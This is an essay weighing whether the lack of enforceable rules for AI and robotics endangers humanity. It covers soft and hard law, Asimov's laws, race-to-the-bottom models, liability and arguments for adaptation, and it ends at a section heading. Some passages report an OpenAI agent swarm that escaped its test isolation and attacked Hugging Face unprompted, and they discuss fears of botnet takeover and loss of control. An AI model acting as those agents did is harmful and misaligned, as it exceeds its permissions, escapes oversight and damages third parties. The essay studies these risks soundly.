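# Does the lack of enforceable ethical rules for AI and robotics endanger humanity's future?

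## What the claim says and what makes a rule enforceable

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as reading text, recognising faces or planning a route. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, increasingly under AI control. A common claim is that no binding ethical rules govern advanced AI and robots, and that this gap puts humanity's future at risk.

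The claim joins two worries, one about slow legislation and the other about the machines themselves. Guy Verhofstadt, then a member of the European Parliament, wrote in Project Syndicate in December 2017 that the European Union often adopts market regulations years after the science that made them necessary, and that it must not hesitate over robots and AI. Torresen (2018), in *A Review of Future and Ethical Perspectives of Robotics and AI*, collects well-known warnings about the machines. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that humans could not compete with AI and "would be superseded", and Elon Musk called AI the "biggest existential threat" the same year. In 2015 Bill Gates counted himself among those concerned about superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human one in almost every field. None of these quotations mentions law, and a person could share Hawking's fear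 without believing that legislation would help, or want strict AI laws for other reasons.

### Five steps in one sentence

Taken apart, the claim has five steps:

1. Binding rules for AI and robots are missing.
2. Developers therefore act less safely than they otherwise would.
3. Harm follows from their conduct.
4. The harm could grow until it reaches humanity's future.
5. Enforceable rules would reduce it.

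Each step needs its own kind of evidence. Anyone can look up whether a binding rule exists. To find out whether its absence makes developers careless, researchers have to compare how developers behave with and without it. Accident and lawsuit records provide evidence of past harm, but no such record exists for harm to humanity's whole future, so that step rests on forecasts and arguments. The last step depends on what the new rules contain and who obeys them.

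Suppose a country has no law on automated hiring. A software vendor skips bias testing because nobody requires it, and its product rejects thousands of qualified women. The lack of a binding rule led the vendor to act less safely, and people lost jobs as a result. This doesn't affect humanity's long-term future. A thousand such cases would strongly support a hiring law, but they wouldn't support the claim that humanity is in danger unless someone could also explain how this kind of damage becomes irreparable.

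The last step in the argument can also fail. The danger might be real and new rules might still not reduce it, because the developer of the dangerous system works in a country that ignores the rules, or because a developer follows every rule but misjudges what the system will do.

### Hard law and soft law

People use "rules" for several things that differ greatly in force. An ethical principle names a value, such as fairness or privacy, without specifying what anyone must do about it. In a technical standard, experts set out in detail how to design or test a product, and manufacturers choose whether to follow it. A company pledge is a firm's public promise about its own conduct, which the firm can usually rewrite. All three are soft law, meaning that they set expectations but carry no legal penalty of their own.

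Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties, which legally bind those they cover. A statute binds people and companies within a legislature's jurisdiction. A treaty binds the states that join it, and those states must then apply it at home. A binding rule can constrain robots without mentioning them, so a lack of robot-specific rules does not by itself show that robots are unregulated. For example, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) called for amendments to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic "to make driverless driving possible".

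Soft law can become enforceable. A statute or a contract can make a voluntary standard compulsory, and a company that breaks a public promise may be liable under ordinary consumer law.

### The five parts of an enforceable rule

A legally binding rule can still be unenforceable in practice. A rule is enforceable when it says who must comply, sets a duty that can be tested, and is backed by a way to detect breaches, a body empowered to act, and a sanction that matters to the offender. For example, a hypothetical ban on companies selling software that guesses job applicants' emotions from their faces, with a €1 million fine for violations, would be easier to enforce than the principle "AI should be fair."

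| Part | "AI should be fair" | The ban with a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Named duty-holder | Nobody in particular | The company that sells the software |
| Testable duty | No, because "fair" has rival meanings | Yes, if the text defines "guessing emotions" |
| Way to detect breaches | None | Only if inspectors can look inside the product or applicants can find out and complain |
| Body empowered to act | None | A regulator or court, if the legislature names one |
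| Sanction that matters | Bad publicity at most | The fine, if it outweighs the profit |

Guidelines that call for "fair" AI are loosely drafted, but their issuers also disagree about what the word means. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 sets of AI guidelines and found that issuers used it to mean the absence of bias, respect for diversity, a right to appeal against a decision, or fair access to the technology. These meanings can conflict. For example, a lender can approve the same share of men and women or apply one cut-off score to everyone, but it often cannot do both when the two groups' scores differ. An inspector cannot identify a breach until somebody chooses which meaning applies.

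The ban does much better, but the right-hand column contains many conditions, and simple arithmetic shows why they matter. If a regulator catches a breach with probability *p* and imposes a fine *F*, a company that weighs only money will comply when *p* × *F* exceeds its gain from breaking the rule. Say the software earns €200,000, the fine is €1 million, and the regulator catches one seller in fifty. The expected fine is €20,000, so breaking the law is profitable. To reverse that, the regulator would have to catch more than one seller in five, or the legislature would have to raise the fine above €10 million. The best-known real law of this type, the EU's AI Act, pairs a list of banned practices with fines, and the same questions about detection and the size of fines apply to it.

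Writing down who owes what is also harder than it looks. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) argues that people can govern a system without understanding its reasoning, as long as they state what it must, may and must not do and then check whether it complied. He asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to translate four English legal statements into code that a computer could check. Three of the translations ran and looked right but contained the wrong rule, and two of those put the obligation on the wrong people. These errors show that a rule can look finished and still assign a duty to the wrong people, though four sentences and an old model prove little about current AI.

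### From Asimov's laws to the robot codes

In 1942, before there were robots that could need rules, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out three laws for the robots in his stories, as The Conversation's *Beyond Asimov* recounts. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that duty. It must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either duty. A further law, ranked above the rest, forbids a robot to harm humanity as a whole.

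South Korea used Asimov's laws as a guide for its Robot Ethics Charter, according to *Science Fiction's Robotics Laws Need Reality Check*. But the laws fail as rules. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, ask how a robot could know all the ways a human might come to harm, or obey every order when people get confused about what instructions mean. The laws also conflict with each other and with themselves. De Kai, in *Chasing the Mirage of "Ethical" AI*, imagines an AI driving a vehicle towards five people, with a switch that would send it into one bystander instead. The First Law forbids both injuring the one and letting the five come to harm. If a human orders the AI to drive straight on, it must obey unless the order conflicts with the First Law, and nobody can settle whether it does. The Conversation gives a less contrived example, in which a military drone both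 follows and breaks the First Law by killing attackers to save its operator's fellow citizens.

De Kai adds two objections specific to modern AI. First, much of what these systems do is communication, such as choosing what a person sees online, and it is very hard to tell whether an act of communication harms anyone. Second, a system that learns from data has no place where an engineer could hardwire a law. He overstates the second objection a little, since developers do train models to follow written principles, though training makes a behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it.

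The most important objection to Asimov's laws is that they bind the robot, and nobody can fine a robot or take away its licence. Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, complained that the stories leave out the people who make, commission and deploy the machines. Their own first law, which Robohub reprints, forbids a human to deploy a robot unless the whole human-robot system meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

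Two of the UK's research councils brought a group together in September 2010 that took the same turn. Boden and the other participants wrote five principles for the people who design, sell and use robots:

- Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm, except for national security.
- Humans are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law.
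- Robots are products and should be safe and secure.
- Designers should not use the illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users.
- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the academics agreed almost unanimously that the greatest moral hazard was the charm of robots, which might let companies and governments pass responsibility to a machine. This concern led to the last principle. The group pointed out that Britain keeps a register of who answers for each car but none for dogs or cats, and thought that robots should be treated like cars. A register of robots would supply the named duty-holder. Boden and colleagues wrote that the principles were "not intended as hard-and-fast laws". They later went into a British technical standard, BS 8611, but did not become law.

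In February 2017 the European Parliament tried to go further. Its resolution declared that Asimov's laws must apply to designers, producers and operators, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a directive on liability (the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused) and to study compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It also suggested a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. That fits oddly with the British insistence on human responsibility, although the resolution also required that responsibility lie with a human for now. The attached code of conduct for engineers was voluntary, and the resolution was in effect voluntary too, because the Commission could refuse the requests as long as it gave reasons (EU Reporter, 2017).

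### Why principles alone do not guide conduct

By then many kinds of organisations were issuing principles for AI. Of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues found, 88% came out after 2016. Companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency appears in 73 of the 84, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, privacy in 47, and solidarity in only 6. No principle appears in all of them. *Responsible AI* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) cites a later count of more than 160 sets of principles.

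Five themes each appear in more than half of the documents, which suggests the start of an agreement, but the documents often lack the parts of an enforceable rule. Thirteen do not specify an audience. The documents that call for responsibility seldom define it, and they differ on whether it belongs to developers, designers, institutions or industry. Jobin and colleagues could not establish who was supposed to enforce the documents' demands. Some of these demands also conflict, since removing bias may require larger and more varied collections of personal data, while privacy calls for giving people more control over their data.

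Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubts that better-written principles would help. He compares AI development with medicine, whose four classic principles closely resemble those on the AI lists. Doctors share the aim of improving patients' health and have a fiduciary duty to patients, which means they must put patients' interests first. A company's managers owe that duty to shareholders. Medicine has revised its norms over centuries, often after atrocities, as with the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which responded to Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared history. Hospitals have ethics committees and precedents that turn principles into daily practice, whereas researchers have tried out methods for building values into software mostly in universities, away from commercial pressure. A negligent doctor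 can lose the licence to practise. The big computing associations can expel members, but those members can still work as programmers.

Part of this is an analogy with medicine, and Mittelstadt grants that principles have not been an unqualified success there either. He also wrote before the EU had its AI Act. The studies he cites offer stronger support. One found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery had little effect on the day-to-day decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of research on codes at work found that they had a discernible effect on unethical behaviour only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. That evidence comes from workplaces in general, but there is no obvious reason why AI laboratories should be an exception. Mittelstadt adds that signing a vague code requires nothing of a developer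 and can improve its reputation at once. This is why critics speak of ethics washing, which means publishing commitments to look responsible or ward off regulation without changing conduct.

Principles are still useful. *From What to How* (2019) calls the gap between principles and practice large, but argues that designing AI together would be harder without a common framework. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that a company's own auditors check each system against the company's declared principles before release. That would add a named duty-holder and a way to detect breaches, but the outside body and the sanction would still be missing.

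### Three sizes of harm

The word "harm" in the claim covers harm on very different scales. Harm to individuals has victims a court can identify, such as an applicant rejected by faulty software or a worker struck by a robot arm. Harm to a society damages things people share, such as elections, the job market or the power grid, and it can be serious even when no single person could prove a loss. Societies can recover from it, sometimes slowly. Harm to humanity's long-term future is by definition irreversible. Writers on the subject call the risk of such harm existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

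Most of the early guidelines focus on harm to individuals. Jobin and colleagues found that the issuers interpreted harm mainly as discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury, and less often as damage to infrastructure or to long-term social well-being. The weakness of those guidelines is therefore good evidence that they protect individuals poorly, but it provides little evidence about the risk of extinction.

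Estimates can also blur the difference between smaller and larger harms. Torresen reports a survey in which 170 AI researchers, of 549 invited, put the chance at about one in three that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. That figure combines outcomes as different as a bad century and human extinction. De Kai at least describes how a smaller harm could lead to a larger one, with AI driving people apart while also putting homemade drones and engineered pathogens within their reach. Each step needs its own evidence, and he offers none for the claim that AI has made genetically engineered bioweapons "a living room technology".

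The size of a harm also changes what a rule has to do. Fines and compensation come after the harm, so they depend on the offender, the victim and the court surviving it. For a harm that nobody survives, the rule has to require something earlier that an inspector can observe, such as a test before release or a licence to build the system. Mittelstadt suggested licensing developers of high-risk AI in 2019, though his example was facial recognition for the police.

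## The case that missing rules endanger humanity's future

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the effort to build superintelligence to Russian roulette. He says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that the companies are telling everyone, including the government, that their success could well end human life. That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders said AI development should count as a national emergency. He has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

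Others want a ban that could later be lifted. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him and had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

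*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, was signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI developers, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that their companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Society may need more time, they argued, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. They didn't ask for a pause, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

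Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had signed too, and in September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was advancing much faster because it now helped to build its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined a law that would require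 risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of self-improvement. He still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Supporters of a permanent ban and supporters of a speed limit want very different laws, but they make the same arguments about competition, damage that the offender never has to pay for, and irreversible harm.

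### Competition between developers

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain by cooperating, yet each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that no company wants to slow down first because each week it holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers.

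*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's *s*, which is the probability that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster.

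A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill, *µ*, determines how much skill matters relative to recklessness. Dropping every precaution gains a team one point, so with *µ* = 2 the spread in skill is twice the most a team can gain by dropping precautions.

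Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All of them choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now one team trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning gives it *s*, while a rival's win gives it *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*.
- In the cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is now higher by *ε*. That costs it *ε*/*n*.

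The team keeps reducing its safety level, *s*, as long as it gains more than it loses. Gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), where the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. More teams (*n*) and more enmity between them (*e*) both raise that chance.

If teams know their own capability, the weak ones cut the most corners, because they have no other way to win. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's margin decides. The runner-up can overtake only by going below the leader's safety level by more than the gap between them, and the leader takes just enough risk to make that unattractive. With *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70% risk of disaster. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for *µ* = 2:

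| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The pattern is informative, although the percentages depend entirely on the chosen numbers and are not forecasts. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, which surprised the three researchers. Adding teams nearly always raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

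The teams in this model cut corners even though they know a disaster would ruin them too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a newer model with a stronger version of this result. If a catastrophe would hit every player equally, each player suffers the same harm whether it or a rival triggers the catastrophe, so that harm does not affect the decision about who goes first. Players then race even where their expected result is negative, a zone the paper calls the "suicide region".

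The 2013 model also helps to explain why executives might ask for a law that binds them. In the top row, where *e* = 1, each of the five teams chooses *s* = 0.4. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning and a 40% chance that its AI then works, so its overall chance of success is 8%. If a law forced all five to choose *s* = 1, each team's chance of winning would stay the same, but its chance of success would rise to 20%. A team that moved to *s* = 1 alone would win only about 3% of the time.

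The teams could in principle agree on this without a legislature, but antitrust law forbids many agreements among competitors to hold back. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of an antitrust case may deter even joint safety testing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that an agreed pause could violate the same law.

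The model assumes that precautions only slow a team down. Amodei disputes this, even though he is calling for the law. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take an interest in the practice. He sees the same effect at times with customers and the media, and calls it a "Race to the Top". Amodei has a stake in this claim, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices. Reputation also works best for practices that outsiders can see. A recruit can read a published policy but can't tell whether the company skipped a test in the last week before a release. Amodei grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

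The model also has a single prize, whereas today several developers sell rival products and coming second still pays. If second place is worth nearly as much as first, *e* is low and much of the danger goes away, as the right half of the table shows. Similarly, the 2025 model has no suicide region once the winner has to share enough of the prize. Believers in the race argument reply that recursive self-improvement would change this, because the first company to automate its research could gain a permanent lead, and much of their argument depends on that prediction.

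Finally, the teams race only once, whereas real companies compete again at every release. A company can therefore reward a rival's restraint with its own and punish a rival that cheats, which can sustain cooperation for a long time. But this works only if each company can see what the others do and there is always a next round. Companies hide their training runs from each other, and a prize that settles the contest would leave no next round. The race argument is therefore fairly weak for an ordinary product release but much stronger for a hidden sprint towards automated research, if such a sprint is possible.

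Amodei wants outsiders to see more of what companies do. The finding about ignorance need not count against this, because the harm in the model comes from knowledge of capability. His evaluators would check safety practices, and a company needs proof that a rival is keeping its precautions before it can keep its own without falling behind. An evaluator could still do harm by also revealing how advanced a rival was.

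### Damage larger than the company

A developer without any rivals might still take too little care. In an example with invented numbers, an AI system has a 1% chance of causing a loss of $1 trillion, which costs society $10 billion in expectation. The developer could remove the risk for $5 billion, and society should want it to. But the developer is worth $100 billion, and a court can't take more than that. The developer's own expected loss is therefore 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, and a company that weighs only money won't spend $5 billion to avoid it.

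Economists call such an offender judgment-proof. In general, a company with value *W* that has a chance *p* of causing a loss *L* will spend at most *p* times the smaller of *L* and *W* on prevention. Once the loss exceeds the company's value, a larger loss gives it no reason to spend more. The developer in the example would face the same expected cost of $1 billion even if the loss were $100 trillion.

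The example's weak premise is the size of the company. The precaution pays for itself once the developer is worth more than $500 billion, and investors expected Anthropic's planned stock-market listing to value it at more than $2 trillion, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* On paper, such a company could pay for the whole $1 trillion loss, or for the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that Amodei fears from a botnet. The example therefore fits a start-up much better than a market leader, unless the loss is far larger.

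But a company's market value depends mostly on the profits investors expect from it, and few investors would keep their money in a company that had just caused the worst accident in history. The victims would also have to prove in court who was at fault. If they succeed in one case out of four, even the richest developer's expected liability falls from $10 billion to $2.5 billion, so it too rejects the $5 billion precaution.

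Compulsory insurance, which the European Parliament has suggested for robots, could partly solve this problem. An insurer that had to cover the whole loss would charge at least $10 billion for the risky version of the system and far less for the safe one, so the developer would save money by taking the precaution. This works only if the insurer can pay $1 trillion without going bankrupt itself. The insurer would also have to price an event that has never happened. Insurance is therefore better suited to large, recurring accidents than to a single unprecedented one.

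Reputation helps less here than it seems. A company that loses all its customers loses its entire value, which is the $100 billion already counted in the example. Fear of scandal can make a company more careful about smaller accidents that it would survive, and that care may also prevent some big ones, but it can't raise the company's maximum possible loss.

Managers would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, so they have reasons to avoid one that don't appear in the company's accounts. This is a real objection to the example, which considers only the company's finances. The competition argument partly answers it, since managers who expect a rival to take the same gamble don't make themselves safer by refusing it.

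Amodei therefore concludes that the law needs both tools. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei argues that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause through carelessness, but that liability alone is not enough.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Much of safety law grew out of accidents. After an air crash, investigators look for the cause and regulators change the rules, which makes later flights safer. People who fear for humanity's future think AI could cause a harm that society could not learn from in this way, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. Afterward, there would be no court left to award damages, or the courts would have no power over the offender. A government that waits for proof of such a danger will not act until the disaster has happened.

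A society that delays a powerful system can still build it later, but it can't go back if it builds the system and loses control. This is why the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wrote about an option to buy time. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, accept a modest form of this reasoning. They are unsure how close the companies are to automating research, and they recommend preparing now with measures that would do little damage if the fear proved exaggerated.

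Delay can also do irreversible harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that was cured only a few years later. If AI would speed up medicine, some people will die because of a slowdown. Those who want a slowdown can answer that extinction would kill everyone, but this argument works only if the chance of extinction is high enough and a delay lowers it. Amodei thought little of the 2023 pause letter because he doubted that a pause at that time would lower the risk. The models could not yet act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show the faults that researchers need to study, and he thinks that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

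Another doubtful premise is that the catastrophe would come without warning. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it alarmed many people. If AI accidents get worse gradually, lawmakers can learn from the smaller ones before the worst happens, as they did with aircraft. Whether they could act in time depends on how quickly the accidents get worse. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a day to say hello. The EU took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. If Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months between a harmless swarm and a very destructive one is roughly right, a legislature that began work after the warning would finish too late, though it would have plenty of time if the interval were ten years.

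The argument from irreversibility also needs a believable account of how AI would cause the disaster. Somebody can imagine an irreversible disaster from almost any new technology, and a legislature that banned technologies on that basis alone would ban nearly all of them.

### Why early, and why everywhere

The demand for rules that bind before deployment follows from the second and third arguments. A penalty deters too little if the company can't pay it or nobody is left to collect it, so the duty has to apply earlier, for example by requiring a test before release.

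Even a law that applies from the day a model is released may come too late. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* recounts that OpenAI was still testing the model behind the Hugging Face attack and had not released it, so such a law would have missed it. This is why evaluators would work inside companies and watch how they train their models, and why there would be a limit on how fast companies can use AI to build AI, which they mostly do out of public view.

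The competition argument implies that the rules must cover everyone. In the race model only the winner's precautions count, and a law that binds two of five teams slows those two and makes the other three more likely to win. In a passage that the same article quotes in order to attack it, Amodei accordingly argues that regulating all US frontier companies is the most effective way to slow down, because it reaches those that won't cooperate. The same reasoning applies to countries. The Toda Peace Institute argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei describes, governance can't stop at a coalition of democracies. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, signed the July statement with the comment that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real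 AI risk’*.

Russell's demands in Europe are somewhat different, because the EU already has binding rules for frontier models. In November, he signed an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce them fully. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the signatories complained that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. They also asked for an international board on AI stability, which Canada had proposed.

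Whether countries need a treaty with penalties depends on what kind of race they are in. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty about the technology. The New Indian Express describes the four situations that result:

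- Both states pause of their own accord.
- Both race.
- Both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- The leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up.

If two rival states would both rather pause, proof that the other is pausing matters more than penalties, because each would pause if it could see the other doing so. This argument seriously challenges the view that the states face a prisoner's dilemma, though it comes partly from an organisation that campaigns for a ban and would like an agreement to be possible. It also depends on how large an advantage leaders believe the winner would gain, since a larger advantage makes fewer agreements rational. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

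Amodei's plan fits the last of the four situations, since he wants to slow down while restricting China's access to chips. According to the newspaper's account of the model, a laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of the catastrophe, and a chip shortage does not make it more afraid. Sharing accident data with Beijing might therefore do more for a slowdown than export controls.

Any of these agreements would need a way to detect cheating. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It left out underground tests, which other countries could not detect that way. A data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

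## The case against new binding rules

Opponents of new binding rules make two arguments. The first is that existing law and gradual adaptation can cope with AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), makes the best-known case for adaptation. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a case for soft law. The second argument is that binding rules could do more damage than the technology. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries about what a US president would do with power over AI companies, and Thierer worries about global regulators.

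The two arguments are in tension. If AI is an ordinary technology, a government that controls it gains only ordinary power. If AI is as powerful as Amodei fears, a government that can shut down or commandeer a model is alarming, but old laws and patience also look less adequate.

### Slow adoption, control and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Both transformed the economy, but over decades. Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies have to turn it into products, and then people have to learn to use those products well. Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, give programming as an example. The invention is the language model, and the product is a code editor with AI built in. Early users make simple apps with it, and extreme personalisation of software comes only after people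 adapt to it.

Factories show why adaptation takes so long. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories around electric power and retrained their workers. Caution rightly slows adaptation further where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in real hospitals.

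If adoption is this slow, lawmakers have time to watch and learn. A medical regulator can adjust its existing rules as hospitals adopt AI, without a general AI law.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that most controls belong where people use AI rather than in the model itself. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a friendly email inviting a colleague to open an attachment. The attachment could be a budget or a virus, and the model doesn't have the information to determine which. An email filter can scan the attachment, and the colleague's computer can block it from running. Similarly, a company can limit an AI agent's permissions, audit its work and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to give an AI system an important job only after it has done well in less important ones, so a system that wildly misreads its instructions should fail early, before it can do much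 harm.

They advise governments to build resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They argue that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so governments should prefer measures that help whichever forecast turns out to be right. Restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies would not do this, because it would leave fewer people able to study and defend against AI, and a fault in one company's model could affect everyone at once.

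*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that it doesn't follow that AI will keep behaving like past technologies. This criticism is fair, because the early years of a slow technology can look the same as those of one that later speeds up. The critic still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, but because AI is so abnormal that the United States can't risk slowing down its defences.

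The attack on Hugging Face raises a more damaging objection. The agents were still in OpenAI's own tests, so the attack did not depend on any hospital or bank adopting them. Slow adoption protects the public from products, but not from what a developer runs on its own computers, and the isolation that should have contained these agents failed. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the damage was small and that society coped, which is what resilience means, but that answer gets weaker as swarms of agents become more capable.

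Someone who accepts the whole essay can still support many AI laws. The essay argues against licensing schemes and bans that rest on forecasts of superintelligence. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that this argument doesn't extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

### Soft law and the Collingridge dilemma

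Thierer starts from what he calls permissionless innovation, a general freedom to research and develop AI without prior approval. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, under which developers must wait for a regulator to approve a technology. Some scholars have proposed treating AI systems as unlawful until their makers show that they are harmless. Thierer replies that refusing approval has hidden harms, including products that nobody gets to use, higher prices and fewer jobs. It also stops people from learning by trial and error, and he cites the view that regulation had this effect on nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation in the United States.

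He accepts that precautionary restrictions may be necessary for some uses, such as pervasive police surveillance with facial recognition. But he expects most governance to come from professional bodies, standards organisations and informal agreements between governments, because these can adapt quickly. He thinks soft law may be the only option between countries.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a well-known problem in technology policy in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, a government could easily change its course but doesn't know what harm it will do, so an early rule is likely to be wrong. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

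The Collingridge dilemma, often cited as a reason to wait, supports waiting only when the expected waste from a wrong rule exceeds the expected benefit of a right one. Suppose a legislature has a 30% chance of writing the right rule today. The right rule would prevent $10 billion of harm a year, and a wrong one would waste $5 billion a year. The expected value of legislating now is 0.3 × $10 billion − 0.7 × $5 billion, a loss of $0.5 billion a year, so the legislature should wait. If the right rule would prevent $20 billion of harm a year, legislating now has an expected gain of $2.5 billion a year, even though the chance of writing a wrong rule is still 70%.

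Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. Soft law is easy to correct, but so is a statute with an expiry date. A duty to report accidents may be better still, since early rules are bad because legislatures lack information, and the reports would provide it. Companies can report accidents voluntarily, but those with a lot to hide have the least reason to do so.

Thierer's critics can also point to Mittelstadt's evidence that workplace codes have little effect unless organisations enforce them. Trial and error is a good way to learn only when people survive the errors, so Thierer's examples support his point well for a bad chatbot or a clumsy warehouse robot, but much less well for an AI system that its developer can't stop.

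### Three kinds of lawsuit

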